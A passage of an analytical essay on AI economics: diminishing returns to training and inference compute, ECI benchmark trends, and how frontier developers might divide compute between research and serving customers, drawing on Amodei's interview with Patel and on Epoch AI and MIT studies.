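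That estimate combines results from different models and tests, so the exact number deserves little weight. It also applies to growth beyond o1's level, whereas DeepSeek's large gain for little compute came from adding reinforcement learning to a model that had received little of it. In 2026, Ord expected that developers could increase reinforcement learning roughly tenfold before it cost as much as pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Outsiders can't check how much of that increase is still available, because developers rarely publish the figures.

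### More compute per answer

A finished model can also use more compute on each question, by reasoning for longer or by making several attempts and choosing among them. Ord found from the o1 charts that a hundredfold increase in compute per answer raised the contest score from about 20 to 80 percent, nearly twice the gain from a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

OpenAI's "Pro" models use more compute on each answer than the standard versions, and this extra compute has a much smaller effect on the ECI. The table uses scores from Epoch AI.

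| Model | Standard version | Pro version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

At launch, OpenAI charged ten times as much per token for o3-pro as for o3, and twelve times as much for GPT-5 Pro as for GPT-5. Even the largest gain in the table, 3 points, equals less than three months of progress at the recent pace. The gains are small compared with the error ranges, but they have grown with each release since GPT-5, which suggests that newer models make better use of extra compute. The standard versions already reason at length, so the table shows only the gain from additional reasoning.

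Anthropic's most capable models are expensive to run too. Claude Fable 5.2 leads an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, with a score of 65. It averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task and produced almost four times as many tokens as the median model (O'Shei 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). An earlier version, Fable 5, cost twice as much for about 6 percent more performance, according to The Decoder. These are customer prices, which include a profit margin, and a larger underlying model may account for part of the difference.

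A developer trains a model once, but capability gained from longer answers uses serving compute every time a customer asks a question. If a new model needs three times the compute per answer, the same chips can answer only a third as many questions, unless the developer finds savings elsewhere.

### How quickly the cost falls

Ord argues more broadly that pre-training, reinforcement learning and longer answers all need exponentially more input to deliver steady gains. He expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027 on. He also warns that benchmark charts can hide this problem if they leave out cost, because scores keep rising if developers spend ever more on each answer.

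Epoch AI replies that the cost of any particular capability falls quickly once a model has reached it. In 2025 it found that the price of matching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark, though the fastest falls were recent and might not last. Recent scores fit this pattern. GPT-5.4 Mini, a small, cheap model released in March 2026, scores 149.3 on the ECI, almost the same as GPT-5 from seven months earlier. The even smaller GPT-5.4 Nano scores within a point of o3, OpenAI's best model in April 2025.

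In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT (2025) estimated a slower decline, with the price of a given score on difficult benchmarks falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms.

Ord is mostly concerned with the cost of surpassing the best existing model, while Epoch AI's evidence is mostly about the cost of matching an older one. When matching an older model costs less, a developer can use the savings to push further. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, a developer that never enlarged its training runs would still gain about 7 points a year, roughly half the recent pace.

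Falling costs also help developers with small budgets. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, compares a developer whose training budget starts at $1,000 and grows 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" one that spends $1,000 every year. A brief on the paper, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), reports that the gap in loss between their models first widens and then closes. Better hardware and algorithms improve both models, and the leading model gains less and less from its extra money as its loss approaches the minimum.

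If a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years and better algorithms double its effect every eight months, the meek developer's effective compute grows fourfold a year and its rival's grows about 14-fold. In a rough calculation using the Chinchilla exponent, the gap between their losses peaks after a little over three years at about 24 percent of the reducible loss they started with. By the tenth year it falls to 10 percent.

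On the ECI, however, the two never converge. Scores rise with the logarithm of compute and have no ceiling, so a budget that grows 3.6-fold a year adds about 5 points to the lead every year. Whether the rich developer's advantage disappears depends on whether small differences in prediction still matter. They soon stop mattering for simple tasks, because both models succeed, but they may matter a great deal for long or difficult tasks and when AI systems compete directly. The MIT researchers acknowledge the competitive case and are unsure whether their model holds when developers train on synthetic data.

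This result suggests that if a company sells mainly to customers with simple needs, its lead may be worth less each year even while its score keeps rising.

### Why progress has been steady

Capability can rise steadily even when returns to compute are diminishing, although many people see a steady rise as evidence against diminishing returns. If returns are logarithmic, capability rises in a straight line whenever compute grows by a constant factor each year. For example, if every tenfold increase in compute adds 9 points and compute grows tenfold every year, capability rises by 9 points a year, but each year's gain takes ten times as much compute as the last.

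Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 ECI points. Better methods accounted for about 0.30 units, leaving 0.25 for compute. With their value of *k*, a gain of 0.25 units implies training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. This agrees with a separate estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, of four- to fivefold growth a year since 2010.

The next table shows what would happen if compute grew more slowly while methods kept improving at the same speed.

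| Yearly growth in training compute | ECI points from compute | ECI points from methods | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| 2-fold | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| None | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Ho and colleagues' figure for methods is very uncertain. It ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or about 2 to 12 ECI points, mainly because three families of models are too few to estimate *k* precisely. If the low end is right, progress would nearly stop without more compute.

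Methods might also improve more slowly if compute stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress in pre-training has been faster at large scales, about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier against 1.5-fold for small models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *A* and *T* are both 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* to 100 leaves capability unchanged unless *T* also rises, so a developer that discovered much better methods could not benefit from them without more compute.

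They add that developers may have found methods suited to large scales because they expected more compute. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that don't need more of it, so the bottom row of the table may not be too optimistic after all.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the ECI, 12 points more than GPT-4.5, although its final training run very likely used less compute. OpenAI had previously raised training compute about 100-fold from each whole-numbered GPT to the next.

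Epoch AI's explanation for the change is that post-training then offered OpenAI more improvement per dollar than a bigger pre-training run. OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have meant more experiments, more training problems and more time. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and the public had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore took a smaller model and applied as much post-training as it could.

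A smaller model is also cheaper to serve. Epoch AI doubts that this was decisive, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it, using the large model's output to train a small one.

OpenAI's total spending on research compute, including experiments and training, rose in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks the total compute behind GPT-5 was probably larger than that behind GPT-4.5. The company had moved compute from one research use to another with a higher marginal return. A weak return to larger pre-training runs therefore does not show that extra research compute is worth little, because a developer can use it for something else.

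The 12-point gap exaggerates the benefit of this move. Unlike GPT-4.5, GPT-5 can reason at length before it answers, so answering customers' questions takes more compute than the model's size suggests.

Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once post-training had become too large to expand cheaply. Few reliable figures exist for models released since 2024, but there is some indirect evidence. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that among models with published sizes, larger ones tend to answer more accurately on its test of factual knowledge. Claude Fable 5 beat the previous leader on that test by 7 points, mostly through greater accuracy, which suggests it could be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models.

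### Did scaling stall?

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion and later released as GPT-4.5, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued.

The ECI record gives these claims some support. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and nearly a year later the best model, Claude 3 Opus, scored only 126.5. GPT-4.5 then scored 137.6, 11 points more than GPT-4. OpenAI usually increases compute 100-fold per generation, which implies a tenfold increase for half a generation. If GPT-4.5 used ten times the compute of GPT-4, compute alone should have added about 9 of those points, leaving surprisingly few, about 2, to two years of better methods.

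The claims failed as a forecast for AI as a whole. The best score on the index rose from 136.6 in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, to 162.5 in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 still held the record on 1 September, but two models released since then, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now top the index. Epoch AI puts the trend at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models up to GPT-4.5.

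Larger training runs explain only a small part of this. At 9 points per tenfold increase in training compute, developers would have had to multiply compute by more than 30 every year to gain 14 points a year from larger runs alone. Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. One of these models, o3, scored 21 points more than GPT-4. Three times the compute accounts for 4 of those points, or 7 on the highest estimate of the return. The rest of the gain, between two thirds and four fifths, must have come from better methods and data, and from more compute per answer.

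Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the acceleration, but its date is uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the pace rose from about 8 to 15 points a year in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Ho and colleagues found a break in the same month, but their method also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulated histories that contained none.

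Higher scores could still reflect developers getting better at passing tests rather than models becoming more capable in general. Ord argues along these lines that reinforcement learning improves the skills that developers can check automatically, which are also the skills that benchmarks tend to measure. Ho and colleagues looked for such an effect by comparing benchmarks that the big developers report results on with benchmarks that they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about 3 ECI points, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Simple gaming of popular benchmarks is therefore unlikely to explain a rise of 26 points, though the comparison can't rule out that benchmarks of every kind favour tasks with clear answers.

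Tests on ordinary work give sceptics some support. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

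## What division of compute would earn the most?

If doubling a developer's research compute doubles the revenue from each chip that serves customers, the developer earns the most by putting half its compute into research. If doubling research compute raises that revenue by only 19 percent, the best research share is 20 percent, and if it quadruples that revenue, the best share is 67 percent. Logarithmic returns to capability are compatible with all of these shares, so Amodei's argument for a middling share also needs a claim about what capability is worth.

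### Amodei's example

Amodei described a company that pays $100 billion a year for compute. Half of the compute serves customers and brings in $150 billion of revenue, and the other half trains new models. That leaves $50 billion, which Amodei counted as profit because his example omits salaries and other costs. He told Patel that the numbers were not exact, but that the industry was heading towards economics like these within a year or two.

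Each dollar of serving compute in this example earns $3 of revenue, a gross margin of 67 percent. The company breaks even when its research share equals its gross margin. If 67 percent of its compute went to research, the remaining $33 billion of serving compute would earn just enough to pay the $100 billion bill. Amodei expects research shares to settle below gross margins, which is why he calls the underlying business profitable.

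OpenAI fell short of that threshold in 2025, with a gross margin of 33 percent and about half its compute in research. Anthropic met it in the first half of 2026. It kept at least 81 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving paying and free users, by Tom's Hardware's estimates, and put about two thirds of its compute into research. Its revenue exceeded its compute bill by $7.3 billion. Other costs exceeded that surplus, so the company had an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, although it made its first operating profit in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times.

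Amodei used another example to explain why AI companies lose money despite good margins. A model cost $1 billion to train last year. This year it earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes $2 billion over its life. But the company is also spending $10 billion to train the next model, so it loses $7 billion this year.

The loss comes entirely from the growth in training costs. If the next model cost $3 billion, the company would break even, and if it cost $1 billion, the company would make $2 billion a year. If training costs didn't grow, training and serving would cost $1 billion each, the same even split as in the $100 billion example. With tenfold growth, research takes 91 percent of compute. Amodei's even split therefore applies to an industry in which training costs have levelled off, but he told Patel that compute was still growing threefold a year.

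Amodei had given an earlier version in August 2025 on John Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint. In it, each model earns twice its training cost and the next one costs ten times as much to train, so the company loses $100 million, then $800 million, then $8 billion. He saw two ways this could end. Models could reach a maximum size, leaving a large and profitable business, or they could stop improving, and the company would lose what it had spent on the last one.

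The newsletter Understanding AI compares such a company to a chain of shops that keeps opening new branches. The chain loses $10,500 in one period and $14,500 in the next, even though its older shops all make money. The comparison is a little generous to AI companies, because a shop can earn money for decades, while a model earns money only until customers move to a better one.

GPT-5 probably didn't repay its development costs while it was OpenAI's main model. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI made about $2 billion of gross profit from all its products in those four months. It had spent about $5 billion on research and development, including staff, in the four months before the launch. At that rate of profit, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn back the cost. The choice to count four months of spending is somewhat arbitrary, and some of the research will also help later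 models.

Anthropic's accounts for 2026 fit Amodei's claim better. In the first half of the year, the company had about $10.8 billion left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. Its entire compute bill for 2025, including the cost of serving customers, was $7.3 billion. Some of the research behind the models it sold took place in 2026, but the gap is wide enough that those models probably repaid the cost of the compute used to develop them.

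### The share that maximises revenue

Patel objected that Amodei was treating research's half share of compute as a constant. If AI is progressing quickly and more compute would speed it up, he argued, a company should put more than half into research and accept making no profit. Amodei answered that a company that served no customers would have no revenue, and so could not raise money or buy next year's compute, while one that did no research would soon fall behind and lose its customers. He concluded that the answer lies in between and took 50 percent as a "stylized fact".

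To find the best share, one has to specify how research affects revenue. With a research share of *s*, serving compute is proportional to 1 − *s*. Suppose that the revenue from each unit of serving compute grows as *s*^β. The value exponent, β, is the percentage by which that revenue rises when research compute rises by one percent. Total revenue is then proportional to

(1 − *s*) × *s*^β

The company has already committed to its compute bill, so the share that maximises revenue also maximises profit. The logarithm of the expression is ln(1 − *s*) + β ln *s*. Its slope is β/*s* − 1/(1 − *s*), which equals zero when

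*s* = β/(1 + β)

At a research share of 50 percent, moving one percentage point of total compute into research raises research compute by 2 percent and cuts serving compute by 2 percent. The move pays only if β is above 1. At a research share of 20 percent, the same move raises research compute by 5 percent and cuts serving compute by 1.25 percent, so it pays if β is above 0.25.

The table shows the best share for four values of β, and how much revenue a company would lose by choosing a different share.

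| β | Best research share | Revenue lost at 20% | Revenue lost at 50% | Revenue lost at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | none | 21% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 7% | 8% | 35% |
| 1 | 50% | 36% | none | 16% |
| 2 | 67% | 78% | 16% | 1% |

With β at 1, a company that devotes between 40 and 60 percent of its compute to research earns at most 4 percent less revenue than it would at the best share. It would struggle to find the best share by trial and error, because new models, price changes and rivals' launches change revenue by much more.

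Profit is more sensitive than revenue to how compute is divided, because the compute bill stays the same. In Amodei's example, with β at 1, raising the research share from 50 to 70 percent lowers revenue from $150 billion to $126 billion and nearly halves profit, from $50 billion to $26 billion.

Amodei described the choice as what to do with an extra $20 billion, but moving that compute into research would give up the $60 billion it would have earned from customers. To make up for this, each remaining dollar of serving compute would have to earn $5 instead of $3. The move increases research compute by a factor of only 1.4, so β would have to be at least 1.5 to raise earnings that much. Patel's proposal therefore works only if revenue rises fairly steeply with research compute. Amodei's "not 5%, not 95%" barely limits the answer, since it fits any β between about 0.05 and 19.

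### From capability to value

A logarithmic capability curve can produce any of the shares in the table. Suppose that ten times the research compute raises a model's ECI score by 9 points, the central estimate for larger final training runs. If each point raises the value of serving compute by 6.6 percent, β is 0.25 and the best share is 20 percent. At 29 percent per point, β is 1 and the best share is half, and at 67 percent, β is 2 and the best share is two thirds.

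Amodei described this link on Cheeky Pint, saying that if he spends ten times as much on a model, it might go from the level of a clever undergraduate to that of a clever PhD student. He said pharmaceutical companies often tell him that the better model is worth about ten times as much. Taken at face value, that puts β near 1, which supports his figure of one half much better than logarithmic returns do. But this is a seller's account of what customers say, and they may not pay ten times as much once a rival offers the same quality.

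The result is different if value rises in proportion to capability itself, so that every ECI point adds the same number of dollars. The value of a unit of serving compute is then *v* + *a* ln *s*, where *v* is its value if all compute went to research and *a* measures how much research adds. Revenue is proportional to

(1 − *s*)(*v* + *a* ln *s*)

and is highest when (1 − *s*)/*s* = *v*/*a* + ln *s*. If *a* is 0.2*v*, the best share is about 22 percent. If *a* is 0.5*v*, it is about 45 percent. With the smaller value of *a*, raising the research share from 25 to 50 percent makes each unit of serving compute worth 19 percent more. With the larger one, it makes each unit worth more than twice as much.

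The rule *s* = β/(1 + β) still holds here if one measures β at the best share, where it is 0.29 in one case and 0.83 in the other. But β falls as research compute grows, so the best share is smaller for a larger company, whereas on the power curve it is the same for companies of any size. With ten times the total compute, the best share drops from 22 to 16 percent in the first case and from 45 to 25 percent in the second.

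Amodei's claim was about companies that already spend about $50 billion a year on research. That level of spending affects the best split only if β falls as research grows, as it does when value rises linearly with capability. If customers will pay a fixed percentage more for each point of capability, a company spending $500 billion should divide its compute the same way as one spending $5 billion.

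Under the power curve, a company that doubles its compute and keeps the same split has twice as many chips serving customers, and each one runs a better model. If β is 1, its revenue quadruples. This happens because training is a fixed cost and serving a variable one. Once a developer has trained a model, any number of chips can run copies of it. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automates the economy, is built on the same distinction. The fourfold gain assumes that the company can sell twice as much work without lowering its prices, which becomes less plausible as it grows.

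### Training a model and running it

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, written by Ege Erdil in 2024, gives another argument for an even split. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers were then training models on about 10 trillion tokens, and processing a token in training takes roughly three times as much compute as in use. OpenAI therefore seemed to be using about as much compute to run its models as to train them, and Erdil asked why neither amount was far larger than the other.

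His explanation is that developers can substitute one kind of compute for the other. A small model trained for longer can match a larger one and costs less to run. Epoch AI's list of such techniques includes distillation, which also uses more compute in training to save compute later. In the other direction, a model with less training can match one with more by reasoning for longer or making several attempts.

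Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute to train a model and 100 units to run it. If ten times the training compute lets the model do the same work with a tenth of the running compute, the developer can use 10 units for training and 10 for running, and get the same performance with 20 units in total instead of 101.

More generally, suppose that multiplying training compute by 10^*p* lets a developer divide running compute by 10^*q*. The plan that uses the least total compute then puts a fraction *q*/(*p* + *q*) of it into training. This is half when *p* and *q* are equal, and two thirds when ten times the training compute cuts running compute by a factor of 100. Erdil relied on a review by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), who concluded that a typical technique cuts either training or running compute by a factor of about ten and increases the other by slightly more than a factor of ten.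 The best split would be very uneven only if *q* were at least ten times *p*, or the reverse.

Erdil's formula has the same form as *s* = β/(1 + β), with *q*/*p* in place of β, but it applies to a different division of compute, between training a model and running it. It takes performance and demand as given, so it does not determine how good the model should be. It also leaves out the experiments that come before the final training run.

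OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 shows how much it matters whether one counts only final training runs or all research. Final runs took 22 percent of what it spent on final runs and serving combined, which is within the factor of ten that Erdil allowed. But all research took about 74 percent of its compute spending. If OpenAI had spent as much on final runs as on serving, with final runs still about a tenth of research, research would have taken about 91 percent.

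Erdil warned that developers could use up the known ways of trading running compute for training compute, in which case running models could come to take most of the compute. His calculation also assumes that a developer knows how much demand there will be for its model. The tradeoff he describes still helps determine β. If research halves the compute a model needs for each task and prices stay the same, each unit of running compute earns twice as much.

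Forecasts of the split vary widely. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses a forecast by Dean (2024) in which training takes 40 percent of compute from 2024 to 2026 and 20 percent by the end of 2027. It contrasts this with *GATE*, in which training takes 90 percent in 2024 and 70 percent in 2028. Some of the difference probably comes from different definitions of training, since Dean treats research experiments as a separate use. The training share falls over time in both forecasts.

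### Research that pays off later

The formula assumes that research raises revenue immediately, but a company gives up revenue this year for a better model next year. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) therefore treats the choice between training and serving compute as a multi-year problem. It treats only the mix of staff and research compute as a choice that a company can make one year at a time.

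A two-year version of the calculation shows the effect of the delay. Suppose that this year's research improves only the models sold next year. The best split is then

research compute ÷ serving compute = β × next year's revenue ÷ this year's revenue

where the company discounts next year's revenue because it arrives later. If β is 1, revenue is steady and the discount is 10 percent a year, the best research share is 48 percent instead of 50. If revenue triples, the share rises to 73 percent, because the company will sell the improved model in a much bigger market. Even with β at only 0.25, tripling revenue brings the best share to 41 percent.

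Fast growth therefore justifies a much larger research share than the basic formula gives, though the share should shrink as growth slows. This helps explain why it could have been sensible for Anthropic to have two thirds of its compute in research while its revenue was growing 14-fold. It also weakens Amodei's case for giving research half of compute during the present boom, but supports that share for the later, steadier industry he had in mind. The calculation assumes that research keeps its value for exactly one year. The research share should be larger if the research also helps later models, and smaller if a rival matches it within four months.

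Amodei's point about raising money implies a lower research share. If each dollar of revenue today is worth $2 to the company because it lets the company buy compute it could not otherwise afford, the right-hand side of the equation halves. With β at 1 and revenue tripling, the best research share falls from 73 to 58 percent.

Anthropic had plenty of money in the first half of 2026. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to figures quoted by thezvi, nearly 15 times its compute bill for the half-year. Investors had supplied far more than customers had, though they might not have done so if revenue had been growing more slowly. Revenue will matter more as its new compute contracts begin. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest will cost $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice Anthropic's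 annual revenue at its second-quarter pace.

The basic formula also assumes that a company can sell twice as much work at the same price. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Li Gan, 2026) assumes instead that the value of AI services rises with the square root of the compute used to provide them. The paper is about how a regulator should pay for safety research, not how a company should maximise profit, but the same assumption can be used here. The best share for research then becomes β/(β + 0.5), which is 67 percent when β is 1 and 33 percent when β is 0.25. Research gets a larger share than in the basic formula because extra customers are worth less. Anthropic's unmet demand suggests that it could still sell more at close to its current prices, so the basic formula probably fits it better for now.

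Chips may also be harder to move between research and deployment than the formula assumes. As Gan points out, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly. A company that wants to change its split by 20 percentage points may have to wait for new hardware.

### Competition for the best model

Customers compare a model with its rivals, so the value of a company's research depends on what other developers do. Patel said that a company that stopped training new models would make a profit for about two months and then lose its margins. Sevilla and colleagues write that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months, and they compare frontier models to infrastructure that loses its value very quickly. thezvi attributes the slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth in the third quarter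 of 2026 largely to its models having become weaker relative to the competition.

Followers also benefit from the growth of compute. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), considers a developer that puts half its compute into research while its total compute quadruples every year. If the developer started a year later, it would have four times as much compute and could do the same research with an eighth of it. A follower can therefore stay a year behind the leader and keep most of its chips for customers. It can also skip many of the leader's experiments, a saving that Gan's calculation leaves out.

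Research earns less when a lead is short-lived. But competition also makes each developer's revenue more sensitive to the quality of its own model, because customers can switch to whichever is best. This gives each developer a reason to spend more on research than would be best for the industry as a whole.

Suppose β would be 0.5 if all developers improved together, so that the best research share for the industry is 33 percent. Suppose also that a developer gains another 1 percent of revenue for each 1 percent by which its research outgrows its rivals'. Each company then faces a β of 1.5 and chooses a research share of 60 percent. Since they all do the same, none gains an advantage, and each earns about a fifth less than if all had stayed at 33 percent. A high research share can therefore be right for a company even when the extra research adds little revenue across the industry.

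### Why margins might stay positive

Amodei agreed that companies will compete to push their research budgets up, but he expects them to remain profitable because there will be few of them. He compared the industry to a Cournot equilibrium. In this standard economic model, each firm decides how much to sell, taking its rivals' output as given. Selling more lowers the price of everything the firm sells, so it stops before the price falls to cost.

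The effect on margins is easy to calculate if demand is linear. Suppose no customer would pay more than $9 for the work done by a dollar of serving compute. With *n* identical developers, the price of that work settles at (9 + *n*)/(*n* + 1) dollars. The $9 is an invented figure, chosen so that three developers earn $3 per dollar of serving compute, as in Amodei's example.

| Number of developers | Revenue per dollar of serving compute | Gross margin |
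|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | 80% |
| 3 | $3.00 | 67% |
| 6 | $2.14 | 53% |
| 10 | $1.73 | 42% |

The gross margin is also the highest research share at which a developer covers its compute bill. In this example, companies that put half their compute into research would make money with three competitors, barely break even with six, and lose money with ten. Amodei told Patel he expects three or perhaps four leading developers, and had earlier told Collison three to six.

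Amodei expects few competitors because a newcomer would need something like $100 billion and a great deal of expertise, and its entry would lower the profits that attracted it. He pointed to cloud computing, where three or four companies earn moderate profits from services that differ less than AI models do. He said Claude, GPT and Gemini have different strengths even within programming, so customers cannot simply switch to the cheapest.

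The Cournot model suits an industry where companies reserve capacity a year or two ahead, because capacity limits how much each can sell. Companies with spare chips and similar AI models might instead undercut each other until prices approached the cost of serving. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) includes both effects, modeling developers that compete on price and research within the limits of their compute clusters. A glut of compute could therefore lower margins even if the number of developers stayed the same.

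Patel asked why the three leading firms were not already profitable if having few competitors protects profits. Amodei replied that they earned a gross profit on their models, but the rising cost of training the next model exceeded it. In a Cournot equilibrium, price stays above the cost of serving, but the difference may not cover research. Patel also argued that even a company in a settled industry would have to keep improving its algorithms forever to protect its margin. Amodei disagreed because he thinks high entry costs and differences between models would protect the margin.

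The more serious threat to margins is that new competitors may soon need less expertise. Patel observed that algorithmic advances in AI already spread unusually fast, and that AI research depends heavily on raw intelligence, which advanced AI would make abundant. Amodei accepted that if AI models can build other models, that ability could spread throughout the economy. He thought this would turn the whole economy into a commodity business at once, and only long after genius-level AI arrives. He may be wrong about the timing, because AI could make it easier to build a competitive model well before it could do everything else. A newcomer would still need chips, so scarce compute might protect the leading developers for longer than their expertise does.

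## How much faster would AI progress if customers' compute went to research?

If a developer's research compute grows fourfold a year, raising its research share from 50 to 70 percent would put it at most about three months ahead of its original path. Turning away every customer and using all its compute for research would put it at most six months ahead. Either lead would take several years to reach its full size, and lost revenue could shrink it before then.

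### Months of compute growth

Going from 50 to 70 percent multiplies research compute by 1.4. Anthropic, with about two thirds of its compute in research in early 2026, could have multiplied it by 1.5 at most. A developer with an even split could double it. If research compute normally grows by a factor *g* each year, multiplying it by *m* brings forward

12 × ln *m* / ln *g*

months of growth. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite a lower estimate, 3.3-fold a year, for all AI chips worldwide.

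| Change in research share | Research compute | Months, at 4-fold growth | Months, at 3.3-fold growth | Months, at 2-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | × 1.4 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| 66% to 100% | × 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| 50% to 100% | × 2 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 12.0 |

The division of compute between research and customers matters more when total compute grows slowly. If the total doubles each year, using customers' compute for research would help research as much as waiting a year for the total to grow.

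These rates refer to compute, which can grow faster or slower than spending. If a dollar buys twice as much compute every two years, a company that triples its spending in a year gets 4.2 times as much compute. Buying short-term capacity at a premium, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, makes compute grow more slowly than spending.

The months in the table are upper limits on the lead. After moving to 70 percent, a developer always has the research compute it would otherwise have had three months later. But it does not yet have the better methods, extra staff and new data that those three months would also have brought, so its lead can't exceed three months. This is true even if AI speeds up its own improvement, provided that total compute grows as before and the developer divides its research compute in the same way.

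### Larger training runs and faster research

Part of the extra compute would go to a larger final training run. At 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in training compute, a run 1.4 times as large would add 1.3 points and one twice as large would add 2.7. This is a one-time gain, since later runs would get no further boost from the shift unless the developer raised the research share again.

A developer could instead put all the extra compute into the final run. If final runs take a tenth of research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, and research gets half of all compute, final runs use 5 percent of the total. Adding 20 percentage points would make the run five times as large and add about 6 ECI points. But the developer could get the same run without taking compute from customers, by cutting its other research from 45 to 25 percent of the total. OpenAI didn't do this, presumably because it valued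 the other research more or did not want a model that costs so much more to serve.

Running more experiments makes methods improve faster, but less than proportionally. This is because researchers try the most promising ideas first and cannot use the results of one experiment to design another that runs at the same time. Gan assumes an elasticity of 0.5, so research speed rises with the square root of compute. On that assumption, 1.4 times the compute makes research 18 percent faster and twice the compute makes it 41 percent faster.

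The extra speed fades as ideas get harder to find. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, uses a standard economic model of this process, in which the rate of improvement depends on experimental compute and on how good the methods already are. With Gan's exponent added, it becomes

rate of improvement = constant × √*E* × *A*^(1−*h*)

where *E* is experimental compute, *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms and *h* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that *E* grows fourfold a year and methods have been improving at a steady rate. A developer that multiplies *E* by 1.4 improves its methods 18 percent faster at first, 8 percent faster a year later and 4 percent faster after two years. Its methods are 1.5 months ahead of the old path after the first year and 2.2 months ahead after the second, and the lead approaches the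 limit of 2.9 months.

The next table adds the gain from the larger final run. It uses the earlier estimate that better methods contribute 7 ECI points a year.

| Change in research share | Research speed at first | ECI lead after one year | Eventual ECI lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | +18% | 2.2 points | 3.0 points |
| 66% to 100% | +22% | 2.7 points | 3.6 points |
| 50% to 100% | +41% | 4.6 points | 6.2 points |

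At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the best score on the index rises by 2.2 points in about two months.

The gain is also modest in a scenario where AI does much of the research. Gan models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The scenario's numbers come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a forecasting group's proposals for slowing AI development. The period lasts 18 months if 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Total compute doubles every six months, and by the end the AI does research ten times as fast with the same compute.

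In Gan's model, the period ends once the developer has done a fixed amount of research. If it multiplies its capability research compute by *m* from the start, the length *T* in months satisfies

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83/√*m*

Moving 20 percentage points of compute from customers to capability research shortens the period from 18 months to 16.2, and moving all 45 points shortens it to 14.6. Both results depend on the exponent of 0.5, which Gan assumed rather than measured. How quickly the AI's research ability grows along the way doesn't affect them, because the 18-month starting figure already includes that growth.

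### Can compute replace researchers?

If a developer adds compute without adding staff, the gain depends on how well compute substitutes for people. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from companies' past choices. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They count 27 yearly observations, although their listed periods add up to 25. Headcounts come from the data company PitchBook, chip rental prices from Epoch AI, and wages from company accounts, job advertisements and salary websites.

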